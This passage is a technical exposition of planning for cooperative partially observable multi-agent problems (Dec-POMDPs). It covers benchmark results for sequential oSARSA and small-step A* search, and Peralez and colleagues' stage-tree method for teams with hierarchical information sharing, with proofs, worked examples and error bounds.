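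No method can avoid this in every case. The conversion adds little to the description of a problem, so a method that solved all converted problems quickly would also solve all Dec-POMDPs quickly, which Bernstein and colleagues' hardness result rules out.

### An hour on one core

To test how much the step that needs less computation helps in practice, Peralez and colleagues adapted oSARSA, Dibangoye and Buffet's 2018 algorithm. It extends SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning method for a single decision-maker, to occupancy states. The algorithm starts from a policy that ignores observations. In each episode it goes through the turns in order, usually choosing the greedy rule but sometimes taking one from a small portfolio: a random policy, one that ignores observations, or one computed as if everybody could see the state. It keeps changes that raise the value. It also occasionally keeps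 one that lowers the value, with a probability that shrinks over time, a technique called simulated annealing. Then it updates the values from the last changed turn back to the first.

oSARSA stores only one continuation per turn. In the sequential version, a greedy step therefore improves one player's rule against the current rules of the players still to come, and the algorithm relies on exploration to escape equilibria such as both workers pulling toward B. The simultaneous version uses the same portfolio but has an integer-programming solver choose the whole joint rule, which makes each step stronger and much slower.

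Each run was limited to one processor core and one hour. The published figures are the best of three random seeds, so they don't show how much the runs varied. In the recycling problem, robots must collect cans without draining their batteries, and collecting a large can takes all of the robots at once. In box-pushing, two robots must work together to move a large box.

| Problem | Players | Stages | Sequential oSARSA | Simultaneous oSARSA | A2C | Independent Q-learning |
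|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | −0.78 | −1.30 |
| Tiger | 2 | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | −184.71 | −165.42 |
| Recycling | 2 | 100 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.40 | 308.72 |
| Box-pushing | 2 | 100 | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | 599.97 | 560.16 |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 100 | 255.18 | out of time | 152.52 | 124.73 |
| Recycling | 5 | 10 | 133.84 | 133.84 | 74.50 | 72.88 |
| Recycling | 7 | 10 | 185.50 | out of time | 85.07 | 91.07 |

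In 28 combinations of two-player problem and horizon, the sequential version did better than the simultaneous one in 11, the two tied in 15, and the simultaneous version ran out of time in two. Peralez and colleagues write that the sequential version outperforms the simultaneous one on all the two-player problems, despite the 15 ties. The advantage is much clearer in larger teams. In 22 tests with three to seven players, the simultaneous version timed out 17 times, tied four times and did worse once. With seven recycling robots, it couldn't handle even two stages.

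The two learning methods are weak baselines. A2C (advantage actor-critic) shifts each player's policy toward actions that turn out better than expected, and in independent Q-learning each player separately estimates the value of their own actions. Both come close to the best value on the two-player recycling problem, where the robots seldom depend on each other. But in the 100-stage tiger problem, they do only slightly better than the −200 that two players would earn by listening at every stage, so beating them there is little evidence that planning in turns is a good idea.

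The ablation tests, which switch off parts of the algorithm, are more informative. Without the portfolio, the sequential version's value for 100 stages of box-pushing drops from 2366.21 to 790.68, well below the simultaneous version's value with the portfolio, so a greedy step that needs little computation is clearly not enough by itself. But the full algorithm is not always the best variant. In a small problem where two players try to meet on a grid, removing the portfolio raised the 100-stage value from 78.37 to 82.14.

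One result is clearly suboptimal. For five players in the tiger problem, the sequential version earned 3.84 over four stages but −5.43 over eight. The team could have earned −4.16 over eight stages by following the four-stage plan and then listening four times, at −2 a stage. oSARSA is guaranteed to approach the optimum eventually, but the guarantee does not cover how close it gets in the first hour.

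Team size also remains a limit. In the tiger problem with ten stages, the simultaneous version ran out of time at three players and the sequential version at six. Six players have 729 joint actions and 64 joint observations, and Peralez and colleagues remark that even loading such a model becomes cumbersome.

### Even smaller steps

A planner can split the choice further by fixing a single action for one player after one history. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) does this with A∗, a search method that keeps a list of partial plans, each with an upper bound on the best value it can lead to. The search always extends the plan with the highest bound. When that plan is complete, it must be optimal, because no other plan on the list can lead to a higher value.

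In earlier versions of multi-agent A∗, each step fixed every player's action after every history of a stage. Once both players have listened in the tiger problem, such a step creates 81 new plans. In an example from Koops and colleagues, the small-step search reaches the next stage by extending six partial plans, creating only 18 new ones. Each small step has at most one branch per action, but the tree becomes exponentially deep.

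Small steps help only if the bounds are tight enough for the search to ignore most of the tree. Koops and colleagues get a bound by assuming that the players share, just once, everything they have observed up to some stage. The extra information can't hurt a team, so the resulting value is at least as high as the true one. The algorithm computes this value by solving shorter Dec-POMDPs with the same search. If one of these takes too long, the algorithm can stop solving it early and use the highest bound left on the list.

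With this method they solved the tiger problem exactly for 12 stages, up from a previous record of six, and the recycling problem for 1,500 stages, up from 80. On box-pushing, the method ran out of memory at five stages with the standard settings, but with a tighter bound they solved it in six seconds. These exact values also explain many of the ties between the two versions of oSARSA. In at least five of the 15, including ten stages of the tiger problem and 100 of recycling, both versions had reached the proven optimum.

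The sequential planner can choose actions for all of a player's histories at once because it holds the continuation fixed, but it may miss the optimum as a result. Small-step A∗ is certain to find the optimum because it leaves the rest of the plan open, though it may have to revisit many combinations of actions. *RS-SDA∗*, the algorithm in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026), extends the small-step search to teams that can communicate only some of the time. It plans for joint histories where the players have been able to share what they saw, and for private histories where they have not.

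*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) gives up the guarantee of optimality to handle longer horizons. Its policies depend only on a player's last few observations, and the search discards partial plans that have made too little progress. A second algorithm computes upper bounds on the optimum by periodically revealing the hidden state to the players. The table compares the results for 100 stages with those of sequential oSARSA, although the hardware and time limits differed.

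| Problem | Sequential oSARSA | A∗ with limited memory | Best known upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
| Box-pushing | 2366.21 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | 234.1 | 265.7 |

The 2366.21 for box-pushing was far above the simultaneous version's value, but it was not the best known. The fast settings of the A∗ method reached 2431.4 in nine seconds, and an older genetic algorithm had already found a policy worth 2420.3. The order is reversed for the Mars rovers, and Koops and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of policies their search has to consider there.

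Figures from Koops and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the largest margins that Peralez and colleagues report. On 40 stages of box-pushing, sequential oSARSA scored 941.07, against 636.28 for FB-HSVI, the earlier solver by Dibangoye and colleagues. Koops and colleagues list 1134.7 for FB-HSVI on 50 stages. Even players who could see everything would earn only about 26 per stage, so ten more stages can't explain a difference of almost 500. FB-HSVI's 40-stage score probably comes from a run that stopped early.

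## A tree for teams in which each player knows what its subordinates know

A planner who picks one player's rule at a time can choose an action for each history separately, but only by holding the later players' rules fixed. In the piano game, that can leave both workers at door B. If we can rank the players so that each one knows everything the players below know, the planner can branch on single actions within a stage and also optimise the later players' replies, and the players can carry out the resulting policy. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez and colleagues prove that each stage of such a problem becomes a common-payoff game with perfect information.

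### Who knows what

Number the players from 1 at the bottom to $n$ at the top. Player $i-1$ is player $i$'s *subordinate*, and player $i$ is player $i-1$'s *superior*. Under *hierarchical information sharing*, player $i$'s observation at each stage contains the subordinate's observation at that stage and the subordinate's action at the stage before. Formally, for every $i$ from 2 to $n$ there is a function $\zeta^i$ such that

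$$\zeta^i(z^i_t)=(u^{i-1}_{t-1},\,z^{i-1}_t).$$

The subordinate's observation contains the same items about player $i-2$, and so on down to player 1. Player $i$'s private history $o^i$ therefore contains the histories $o^1,\dots,o^{i-1}$ of all the players below it. Player $n$'s history determines the whole joint history, though not the hidden state, which no player sees. Every player knows player 1's history.

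Peralez and colleagues use the example of a platoon, a column of autonomous vehicles that drive close together to save fuel and road space. Each vehicle sends its data to the one behind it, so the leading vehicle is player 1, at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the last is player $n$, at the top. With three vehicles, the second receives the leader's latest reading and how hard the leader braked or accelerated one step earlier. The third receives all of this plus the second vehicle's latest reading and previous action. The leader receives nothing from the vehicles behind it. The vehicles share the aim of keeping the same speed and the right gaps.

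That shared aim is a design choice. Wang, Daamen and colleagues, in *Cooperative Car-Following Control*, distinguish autonomous controllers, which set a vehicle's acceleration to suit that vehicle alone, from cooperative ones, which coordinate several vehicles for their joint benefit. Only cooperative controllers give the vehicles a common payoff. *A Dynamic Program for a Team of Two Agents with Nested Information* (2021) treats the two-player case and lists platoons among its applications.

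Peralez and colleagues describe hierarchical sharing as a dominant management style in corporations, governments and armies. Their definition is stricter than usual office practice, because a superior receives everything the subordinate sees, immediately and without penalty, while a manager usually gets a summary some time later. The ranking also concerns only information. No player gives orders, and every player, including the one at the top, follows a rule fixed in advance.

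Several similar models have a different *information structure*, the control theorists' term for who knows what and when. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) assumes that any information a player shares goes to all the others. In a platoon of three, the second vehicle's reading reaches the third but never the leader, so the platoon falls outside that model. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* has a "leader" who acts first and a "follower" who sees the leader's action before choosing. In the platoon, a superior sees what its subordinate did at the previous stage, but not the subordinate's current action.

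The closest match comes from work on the automatic design of distributed programs. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, study infinite games with imperfect information. No algorithm can solve all such games, but one can solve those in which the players can be ordered so that each has access to everything the later players receive. This is the same ranking, with the best-informed player listed first.

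### Building the tree for one stage

At the start of a stage, the planner has an occupancy state $s$ and holds every player's rules for later stages fixed. These rules determine the fixed-continuation value $\beta(x,o,u)$ of each combination of hidden state, joint history and joint action. The planner then builds the stage tree as follows.

1. Chance reveals player 1's history $o^1$, with the probability that $s$ gives it.
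2. The planner picks an action $u^1$ for player 1.
3. Chance reveals player 2's history $o^2$, which contains $o^1$ and adds whatever player 2 alone has seen and done.
4. The planner picks $u^2$, knowing $o^2$ and $u^1$.
5. This continues up the hierarchy until the planner has picked $u^n$. The joint history and joint action are then complete, and the last branch earns the average of $\beta$ over the hidden states that are still possible.

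The players received these histories before anyone acted in the current stage. The probability of $o^{i+1}$ therefore depends on $s$ and $o^i$, but not on the actions the planner has just picked.

A node at player $i$'s turn consists of

$$v^i=(s,\;o^1,\dots,o^i,\;u^1,\dots,u^{i-1}),$$

that is, the occupancy state, the histories revealed so far and the subordinates' current actions. Nothing about the players above $i$ appears in it. The contents of a node are thus a record of the hierarchy, because one can read off which players have already contributed a history and an action. Since $o^i$ contains the other histories in the list, one can also write the node more briefly as $(s,o^i,u^1,\dots,u^{i-1})$.

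The hidden state appears only in the average on the last branch and has no node of its own, so the game has perfect information even though nobody knows the state.

The stage tree differs slightly from the usual textbook format. In Leyton-Brown and Wright's definition in *Game Theoretic Analysis*, each action leads to exactly one node and only the leaves carry payoffs. In the stage tree, an action leads to one of several nodes at random, and rewards are attached to actions instead of leaves. Peralez and colleagues explain in a footnote how to convert the tree to the standard form, by having a chance player move between each pair of players and setting all rewards to zero until play reaches a leaf. For two players, each with two actions and a new two-valued signal, the standard form has 16 leaves, 10 decision nodes and 5 chance nodes.

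### The Bellman equations of a stage

Let $q^i(v^i,u^i)$ be the best expected value after the planner picks $u^i$ at node $v^i$, if the planner also chooses well for all the players above. At the top of the hierarchy,

$$q^n(v^n,u^n)=\sum_x \Pr(x\mid s,o)\,\beta(x,o,u),$$

and for every player below,

$$q^i(v^i,u^i)=\sum_{o^{i+1}}\Pr(o^{i+1}\mid s,o^i)\,\max_{u^{i+1}}\,q^{i+1}(v^{i+1},u^{i+1}),\qquad v^{i+1}=(v^i,u^i,o^{i+1}).$$

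This is ordinary backward induction. The value of the tree is the average over $o^1$ of $\max_{u^1}q^1(v^1,u^1)$.

The planner solves these equations in two passes. The *backward pass* runs from player $n$ down to player 1 and computes $q^i$ for every node and action. The *forward pass* runs from player 1 up to player $n$ and turns the result into decision rules:

$$a^i(o^i)\in\arg\max_{u^i}\;q^i\big((s,o^i,a^1(o^1),\dots,a^{i-1}(o^{i-1})),\,u^i\big).$$

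When the planner reaches player $i$, it has already fixed the subordinates' rules, and $o^i$ contains the histories to which those rules apply. The planner can therefore fill in the subordinates' actions and look up a single node for each history. The resulting rule depends only on player $i$'s own history, so all the players can act simultaneously.

### Why a solution of the tree solves the stage

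Theorem 2.2 of Peralez and colleagues states that any optimal solution of the stage tree is also optimal for the original stage, in which the planner must choose a joint decision rule $a$ to maximise

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\sum_{x,o}s(x,o)\,\beta\big(x,o,a(o)\big).$$

Their proof first splits this choice by player and then by history.

**By player.** Let $Q^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^i)$ be the most the team can still earn once the planner has fixed the rules of players 1 to $i$ and is free to choose the others. Then $Q^n=Q_\beta$, and

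$$Q^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^i)=\max_{a^{i+1}}Q^{i+1}(s,a^1,\dots,a^{i+1}),\qquad \max_a Q_\beta(s,a)=\max_{a^1}Q^1(s,a^1).$$

This is the familiar choice of one player's rule at a time, and each maximum still ranges over whole decision rules.

**By history.** Start with player $n$, and suppose that the other players' rules are fixed. Player $n$'s history determines the joint history, so we can arrange the sum by $o^n$:

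$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\sum_{o^n}\Pr(o^n\mid s)\;q^n\big(v^n,a^n(o^n)\big),\qquad v^n=\big(s,o^n,a^1(o^1),\dots,a^{n-1}(o^{n-1})\big).$$

Each term contains player $n$'s action after one history only. The planner can therefore maximise each term separately:

$$Q^{n-1}(s,a^1,\dots,a^{n-1})=\sum_{o^n}\Pr(o^n\mid s)\;\max_{u^n}q^n(v^n,u^n).$$

Now take player $n-1$. Every history of player $n$ contains exactly one history of player $n-1$, so we can collect the terms that share the same $o^{n-1}$. All of them use the same action $a^{n-1}(o^{n-1})$. By the Bellman equation, they add up to $\Pr(o^{n-1}\mid s)$ times $q^{n-1}(v^{n-1},a^{n-1}(o^{n-1}))$, and hence

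$$Q^{n-1}(s,a^1,\dots,a^{n-1})=\sum_{o^{n-1}}\Pr(o^{n-1}\mid s)\;q^{n-1}\big(v^{n-1},a^{n-1}(o^{n-1})\big).$$

This has the same form as the expression for player $n$, with every $n$ replaced by $n-1$. Repeating the argument down to player 1 gives

$$\max_a Q_\beta(s,a)=\sum_{o^1}\Pr(o^1\mid s)\;\max_{u^1}q^1(v^1,u^1),$$

and the right-hand side is the value of the tree. The forward pass picks an action that attains the maximum at every node it visits, so its rules earn exactly this value. That completes the proof.

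The hierarchy matters when we collect the terms. If player $n$ did not know player $n-1$'s history, one history of player $n$ would be compatible with several of player $n-1$'s. The best action for player $n$ would then depend on what player $n-1$ does after each of those histories, and the planner would have to choose all these actions together. This is why the general one-stage problem is NP-hard.

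The proof also requires $Q_\beta$ to be a weighted sum, as Peralez and colleagues stress. A delivery firm whose score is its average minus one and a half standard deviations couldn't split that score by history in this way, even with a perfect hierarchy of information.

### Two signals about one state

Suppose the hidden state is L or R with equal probability. Player 1 gets a signal, l or r, that is right with probability 0.6. Player 2 sees this signal and one of their own, which is right with probability 0.8. Given the state, the errors are independent. Both players then name a state simultaneously. The team earns 10 if both name the true state, −10 if both name the wrong one, and 0 if they name different states. There is only one stage, so $\beta$ is the reward.

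In one half of the tree, player 1's signal is l, which makes L 60 per cent likely. Player 2's own signal is also l with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it is, the probability of L rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. Otherwise it falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. The backward pass starts at player 2's four nodes.

| Player 1 names | Player 2's own signal | Probability of this signal | Player 2 names L | Player 2 names R | Value |
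|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | l | 0.56 | 7.14 | 0 | 7.14 |
| L | r | 0.44 | −4.55 | 0 | 0 |
| R | l | 0.56 | 0 | −7.14 | 0 |
| R | r | 0.44 | 0 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

The team's expected payoff is 0.56 × 7.14 = 4.0 if player 1 names L and 0.44 × 4.55 = 2.0 if player 1 names R, so player 1 should name L. The half of the tree with signal r is a mirror image, so the whole game is worth 4.0.

In the forward pass, player 1's rule is to name the state that the signal points to. The planner then looks only at the player 2 nodes that this rule can reach. Player 2 names L after l and l, and R after l followed by r. The mirror-image cases work the same way, so player 2's rule is to follow their own signal, whatever player 1's was.

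Player 2 ignores the shared signal, so the players could follow the same plan without sharing, and the best value without sharing is also 4.0. The payoffs are the same as if each player earned the team 5 for being right and lost it 5 for being wrong, so each player should be right as often as possible. Player 2's own signal is more reliable than player 1's, and hearing both never changes player 2's best guess. Sharing therefore makes the best plan in this game easier to find but does not raise its value.

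### How a superior acts on a move it cannot see

A small change to the payoffs makes sharing valuable. Suppose a split is as bad as a double error, so the team earns 10 if both players are right and −10 otherwise. If player 1 names L after the signal l, player 2 now has these options.

| Player 2's own signal | Player 2 names L | Player 2 names R |
|---|---|---|
| l | 7.14 | −10 |
| r | −4.55 | −10 |

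Player 2 should name L even when their own signal points to R, since disagreeing is certain to lose the team 10. The team then expects 0.56 × 7.14 − 0.44 × 4.55 = 2.0. If player 1 names R after l, player 2 should also name R, and the team expects −2.0. So player 1 should follow the signal and player 2 should copy player 1.

The players speak at the same moment, so player 2 can't hear which state player 1 names. Player 2 can still infer that player 1 is naming L, because it knows that the signal was l and that player 1's rule is to name L after l. No superior observes its subordinates' current actions, but the planner can write them into a node because they follow from the subordinates' histories, which the superior knows, and from the rules, which the planner gave to everybody.

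Without sharing, player 2 can't make this inference. The team then does best if both players always name the same state, which is right half the time and earns 0 on average. If each player followed their own signal, both would be right with probability 0.48, and the team would lose 0.4 on average. Sharing therefore raises the value from 0 to 2.0.

The inference works only if player 1 doesn't randomise. If player 1 tossed a coin to choose between L and R, player 2 would know the odds but not the result. The planner can rule out randomising because it can't raise the team's payoff.

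As with the piano, player 1 must also follow the rule, because player 2 can't notice a mistake in time to respond. In a longer problem, player 2 would learn about the mistake at the next stage, when player 1's action reaches them. But that history has probability zero under the plan, so the planner had no reason to choose player 2's action there carefully.

### Why player 1 has to come first

The order of the players makes no difference when the planner picks whole decision rules, as Peralez and colleagues prove, but it matters when the planner picks actions one history at a time.

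Go back to the first payoffs, where a split earns 0, and let the planner start with player 2. The first node contains both signals, because player 2 knows both. By the time the planner gets to player 1, everything player 2 knew is already in the node. Backward induction then lets both players name the likelier state:

| Signals (player 1's, player 2's own) | Probability, given player 1's signal | Both players name | Value |
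|---|---|---|---|
| l, l | 0.56 | L | 7.14 |
| l, r | 0.44 | R | 4.55 |

The average is 6.0, and it is the same in the mirror image. To earn it, player 1 would have to name L in the first row and R in the second, after seeing the same signal l in both. No decision rule can do this, so no legal policy earns 6.0, and the best still earns 4.0. As with the foggy mountain pass, backward induction on the wrong tree gives only an upper bound on what a legal policy can earn.

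The planner could keep the reverse order by going back to whole rules. For each of player 2's 16 rules, the planner would find player 1's best action after l and after r. This gives the right answer of 4.0, but it requires listing player 2's rules, which the stage tree avoids.

Research on forgetful players provides another explanation for the order. If we treat the team as one player who makes all the moves in turn, starting with player 1's and going on to player 2's, this player still remembers player 1's signal at player 2's move and has forgotten only which state player 1 named. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, use the established term *A-loss recall* for when a player remembers having made a choice but not which action it was. One can solve one-player games with A-loss recall in polynomial time, while one-player games with more serious forgetting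 are NP-hard in general.

The usual way to restore a player's memory is to split information sets just enough that the player remembers everything they once knew. The result is called the *coarsest perfect-recall refinement*. According to *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016), a player with A-loss recall can look for a best response in the refined game instead of the original one. For a team without an opponent, a best response is an optimal joint policy. In the two-signal game, the refinement adds to each of player 2's nodes the state that player 1 named, exactly as the stage tree does, and the value remains 4.0.

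If player 2 comes first, the single player has to forget player 2's signal before moving for player 1. The signal is information about the world, so an agreed rule can't restore it. In the refined game, the single player remembers the signal, and the value rises from 4.0 to 6.0. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses the same refinement to measure how much a player would gain from perfect memory alone. Here the gain is 2.0, but the team can't achieve it because player 1 never saw the signal.

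Gimbert and colleagues show that changing only the order of moves can make a game easy to solve. In one of their examples, chance rolls a three-sided die with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, and then Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. They win if their choices match after an even number or differ after an odd one. Alice learns only whether the outcome is 2. Bob sees neither the outcome nor Alice's choice.

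If Alice moves first, the single player who replaces them forgets what Alice knew about the die, so the game lacks A-loss recall. If Bob moves first, the player forgets only Bob's choice, which A-loss recall allows. The two versions have the same strategies and payoffs, and in both the team can win for two of the three outcomes. The order that works again starts with the less informed player, in this case Bob. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable order whenever one exists, in time proportional to the size of the game.

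### Ten nodes instead of 64 joint rules

In the two-signal game, player 1 has two histories and two actions, so it has $2^2=4$ decision rules. Player 2 has four histories, so it has $2^4=16$ rules, and there are $4 \times 16=64$ joint rules. The stage tree has only 10 decision nodes. Two belong to player 1, one for each signal. The other eight belong to player 2, one for each combination of its four histories with player 1's two actions.

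If a third player joins, it sees both signals and a new one. It has eight histories and 256 decision rules, so the number of joint rules rises to 16,384. The tree gains 32 nodes, one for each combination of the eight histories and the four pairs of actions by the player's two subordinates, for a total of 42.

| Players | Decision nodes | Joint decision rules | Rules to compare if the planner first conditions on player 1's signal |
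|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 42 | 16,384 | 256 |
| 4 | 170 | 1,073,741,824 | 65,536 |

The last column is a fairer comparison. Everybody knows player 1's signal, so a planner who uses common information can solve the problem separately for l and for r, even without the stage tree. With two players, that means comparing 8 joint rules for each signal, or 16 in total. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons, but that number still grows much faster than the tree. Each new player roughly quadruples the number of nodes and squares the number of rules to compare.

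In general, the number of joint decision rules is

$$\prod_{i=1}^n |U^i|^{|O^i|},$$

where $O^i$ is the set of player $i$'s possible histories. Peralez and colleagues print $O(|O^*|^{|U^*|^n})$ for the cost of searching through these rules, with stars marking the largest set of histories and the largest set of actions. They appear to have swapped the base and the exponent. For a fixed team, the printed expression grows only polynomially with the number of histories, which doesn't fit the double-exponential cost that they describe in the same sentence. Later in the article, they give a bound with the number of actions at the base, as it should be.

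They give the backward pass a running time of $O(n|\Sigma||U^*|)$, where $\Sigma$ is the set of nodes. The factor $n$ is unnecessary if $\Sigma$ already includes every player's nodes, because the pass computes one value for each action at each node, or 20 values in the two-player game. The forward pass takes less work. It looks up one node for each history, two for player 1 and four for player 2, and skips the four nodes that follow an action player 1 doesn't take.

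The number of nodes still grows quickly with time, because the nodes contain histories. Suppose the two players each receive a new two-valued signal at every stage, with the same hierarchy as before. If we exclude histories that the players' own rules make impossible, player 1 has 32 histories after five signals each and player 2 has 1,024. The stage tree then has 32 + 2 × 1,024 = 2,080 decision nodes, while the number of joint rules is $2^{1056}$, or about 10³¹⁸. After ten signals each, the tree has more than two million nodes.

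## From a single stage to a whole plan

The players in a stage tree move in order of how much they know, from player 1 up to player $n$. Player 1 then moves first in the next stage, without knowing what player $n$ has seen. If a planner joined the stage trees end to end, backward induction could give player 1 a different action for each of player $n$'s histories, and player 1 could not carry out that plan. Backward induction failed in the same way in the two-signal game when player 2 moved first.

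Taking player 1's turns for every stage before anyone else's doesn't help either. What player 1 observes at one stage can depend on what the other players did at the stage before, so the planner would have to know the other players' actions before choosing them.

Peralez and colleagues build a separate tree for each stage and link the stages through occupancy states. The planner uses the joint decision rule produced by a tree to compute the next occupancy state, which covers all the joint histories at once. It never continues from a node at the bottom of a tree. Later stages affect a tree only through the fixed-continuation value $\beta$.

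### One continuation for every history

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in the left or the right locker. Player 2 has seen which, but player 1 hasn't. Only player 1 acts at the next stage, so there are three possible continuations: player 1 opens the left locker, opens the right locker, or calls the depot. Opening a locker is worth 10 if the parcel is there and 0 otherwise, while calling the depot is worth 6 in either case.

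| Player 1's next action | Parcel on the left | Parcel on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| open left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| open right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| call the depot | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the planner picked the best continuation for each of player 2's histories, the table would suggest a value of 10. But player 1 can't tell the two histories apart and has to do the same thing after both, so the most the team can earn is 6. In symbols,

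$$\max_{\beta}\sum_{o}\Pr(o)\,\beta(o)\ \le\ \sum_{o}\Pr(o)\,\max_{\beta}\beta(o),$$

and only the left-hand side corresponds to a policy that the players can follow. The planner has to fix one continuation for the whole tree before solving it.

It also has to solve the tree to find the best continuation. Suppose player 2 can now move the parcel to the other locker, which lowers the shared payoff by 3.

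| Continuation | Parcel on the left: leave it / move it | Parcel on the right: leave it / move it | Value of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| open left | 10 / −3 | 0 / 7 | 8.5 |
| open right | 0 / 7 | 10 / −3 | 8.5 |
| call the depot | 6 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 6 |

Calling the depot was the best continuation when the parcel did not move, but it is now the worst. If player 1 is going to open the left locker, player 2 can make sure the parcel is in it, and the team earns 8.5 on average.

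Solving one tree for every possible continuation would find the exact optimum. There are far too many continuations to do this, so a practical algorithm has to select which ones to keep.

### Point-based value iteration

For this, Peralez and colleagues adapt *point-based value iteration*, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun devised in 2003 for a single decision-maker with partial observations. The method computes good continuations for a sample of occupancy states, in the hope that they also work well at nearby states. A *backup* is one application of the Bellman equation at one occupancy state. The algorithm runs as follows.

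1. For each stage, choose a few occupancy states that the team could reach.
2. Start at the last stage. At each sampled occupancy state, find the best joint decision rule and store it as a continuation for the stage before.
3. Move back one stage. At each sampled occupancy state, solve one tree for every stored continuation. Keep the best combination of a decision rule and a continuation, and store it in turn.
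4. Repeat step 3 until the first stage is done.
5. Add new occupancy states to the sample and start again from the last stage. Stop when the values no longer improve or time runs out.

With 50 sampled occupancy states per stage and one stored continuation for each, step 3 requires solving 50 × 50 = 2,500 trees at every stage. The hierarchy makes solving each tree much faster than the corresponding search through joint decision rules, but the number of trees stays the same.

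In the locker problem, suppose the sample for the next stage contains only the occupancy state that follows if player 2 leaves the parcel alone. The parcel is then equally likely to be in either locker, so the planner stores only "call the depot". Solving the tree with this continuation gives a value of 6, and player 2 never touches the parcel. The planner then adds the occupancy state that follows if player 2 moves the parcel whenever it is on the right. Opening the left locker is best in that state, so the planner stores that action too. It now solves two trees, one for each continuation, with values of 6 and 8.5, and keeps the better one.

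To find new occupancy states, Peralez and colleagues follow random decision rules as well as rules that would be good if the players could see the hidden state or pool their observations. They add a state only if it is far enough from those already in the sample. In the locker problem, only the random rules help. If player 1 could see the parcel, or knew what player 2 knew, moving it would waste 3, so neither of the informed rules moves it. But two of player 2's four decision rules always leave the parcel in the same locker, and a random choice soon picks one of them.

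Every stored continuation is a complete policy for the remaining stages, so the team can achieve the value that the algorithm computes, though the algorithm may not find the best plan.

### Merging histories

A node of the stage tree contains the whole history of the player who moves there, and many histories differ only in ways that no longer matter. In the tiger problem, for example, hearing "left" and then "right" gives a player the same belief as hearing "right" and then "left". Peralez and colleagues therefore describe a node by a *nested-occupancy state*,

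$$s^i=(b^i,\;o^i,\;u^1,\dots,u^{i-1}),$$

which consists of player $i$'s history $o^i$, the current actions of its subordinates and a *nested belief* $b^i$. For player $n$, the nested belief is an ordinary belief, the probability of each hidden state. For any other player, it gives the probability of each combination of the next superior's history and nested belief. In a team of three, player 2's nested belief covers what player 3 may have seen and what player 3 may believe about the hidden state. Player 1's covers what player 2 may have seen and what player 2's own nested belief may be.

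Peralez and colleagues prove that nested-occupancy states contain everything the planner needs to solve a stage tree. They also show how to compute the nested beliefs of the next stage from the current ones. They then use nested beliefs to merge both nodes and histories:

- **Nodes.** Two nodes of the same player are equivalent if they have the same nested belief and the same actions by subordinates. Each action then has the same value at both nodes, so the planner needs to evaluate only one of them.
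- **Histories.** Two histories of the same player are equivalent if they have the same nested belief and contain the same histories of subordinates. The player can follow the same policy after either of them from then on. The planner can therefore drop one from the occupancy state and add its probability to the other.

The rule for nodes is correct at the last stage but, as printed, too broad at earlier stages. Suppose that under the fixed continuation, player 2 will open the left locker next if a bell has rung and the right one if not. Player 3, who knows what player 2 heard, should put the parcel where player 2 will look. Player 3's belief about the parcel and player 2's current action can be the same whether or not the bell rang, but player 3's best move is different. The expression for the value in the proof still contains the subordinates' histories, which the rule for histories compares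 but the rule for nodes does not, so the problem arises only with the rule for nodes.

Merging histories can greatly reduce their number. If two tiger players with the hierarchy have each listened ten times, player 2 knows both series of sounds and has one of $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible histories. For player 2's own sounds, only the number of "left" sounds matters, not their order, so merging histories that differ only in that order leaves $2^{10}\times 11=11{,}264$. Merging player 1's sounds in the same way leaves $11\times 11=121$.

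Dibangoye and colleagues had earlier merged histories by comparing complete distributions over hidden states and teammates' histories. Nested beliefs are smaller, and Peralez and colleagues expect them to allow more merging.

### How far the plan can be from the optimum

Because the sample has gaps, the plan may fall short of the best one. Let $c$ be the largest size of any reward, and let $\delta$ be the largest distance from a reachable occupancy state to the nearest sampled one at the same stage. Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. For a problem with $T$ stages, Peralez and colleagues prove that

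$$V_0^*(s_0)-V_0(s_0)\ \le\ 2c\,\delta\;\frac{1+T\gamma^{T+1}-(T+1)\gamma^{T}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V_0^*$ is the optimal value and $V_0$ the value of the plan.

The proof follows an optimal policy from stage to stage. At each stage, the planner may have no continuation for the exact occupancy state the policy has reached and have to use one computed for a neighbouring state. Because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the occupancy state, this loses at most $\delta$ times the largest possible difference between the values of two policies, which is $2c$ for each remaining stage (before discounting). Adding up these losses gives $2c\delta\,(1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+\dots+T\gamma^{T-1})$, which equals the bound.

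With $\gamma=0.9$, $T=30$, $c=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 1.66. No policy can earn more than about 9.58, so the guarantee is fairly loose even though the sample is dense.

Without discounting, the bound becomes $c\,\delta\,T(T+1)$. This version seems to apply to the experiments, because the published values look like undiscounted totals. In the two-player tiger problem, $c$ is 101, so over 30 stages the bound is about $94{,}000\,\delta$. It therefore guarantees a plan within one point of the optimum only if every reachable occupancy state lies within about 0.00001 of a sampled one. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as the sampled states cover the reachable ones more densely, but we can't use it to judge how good a particular plan is.

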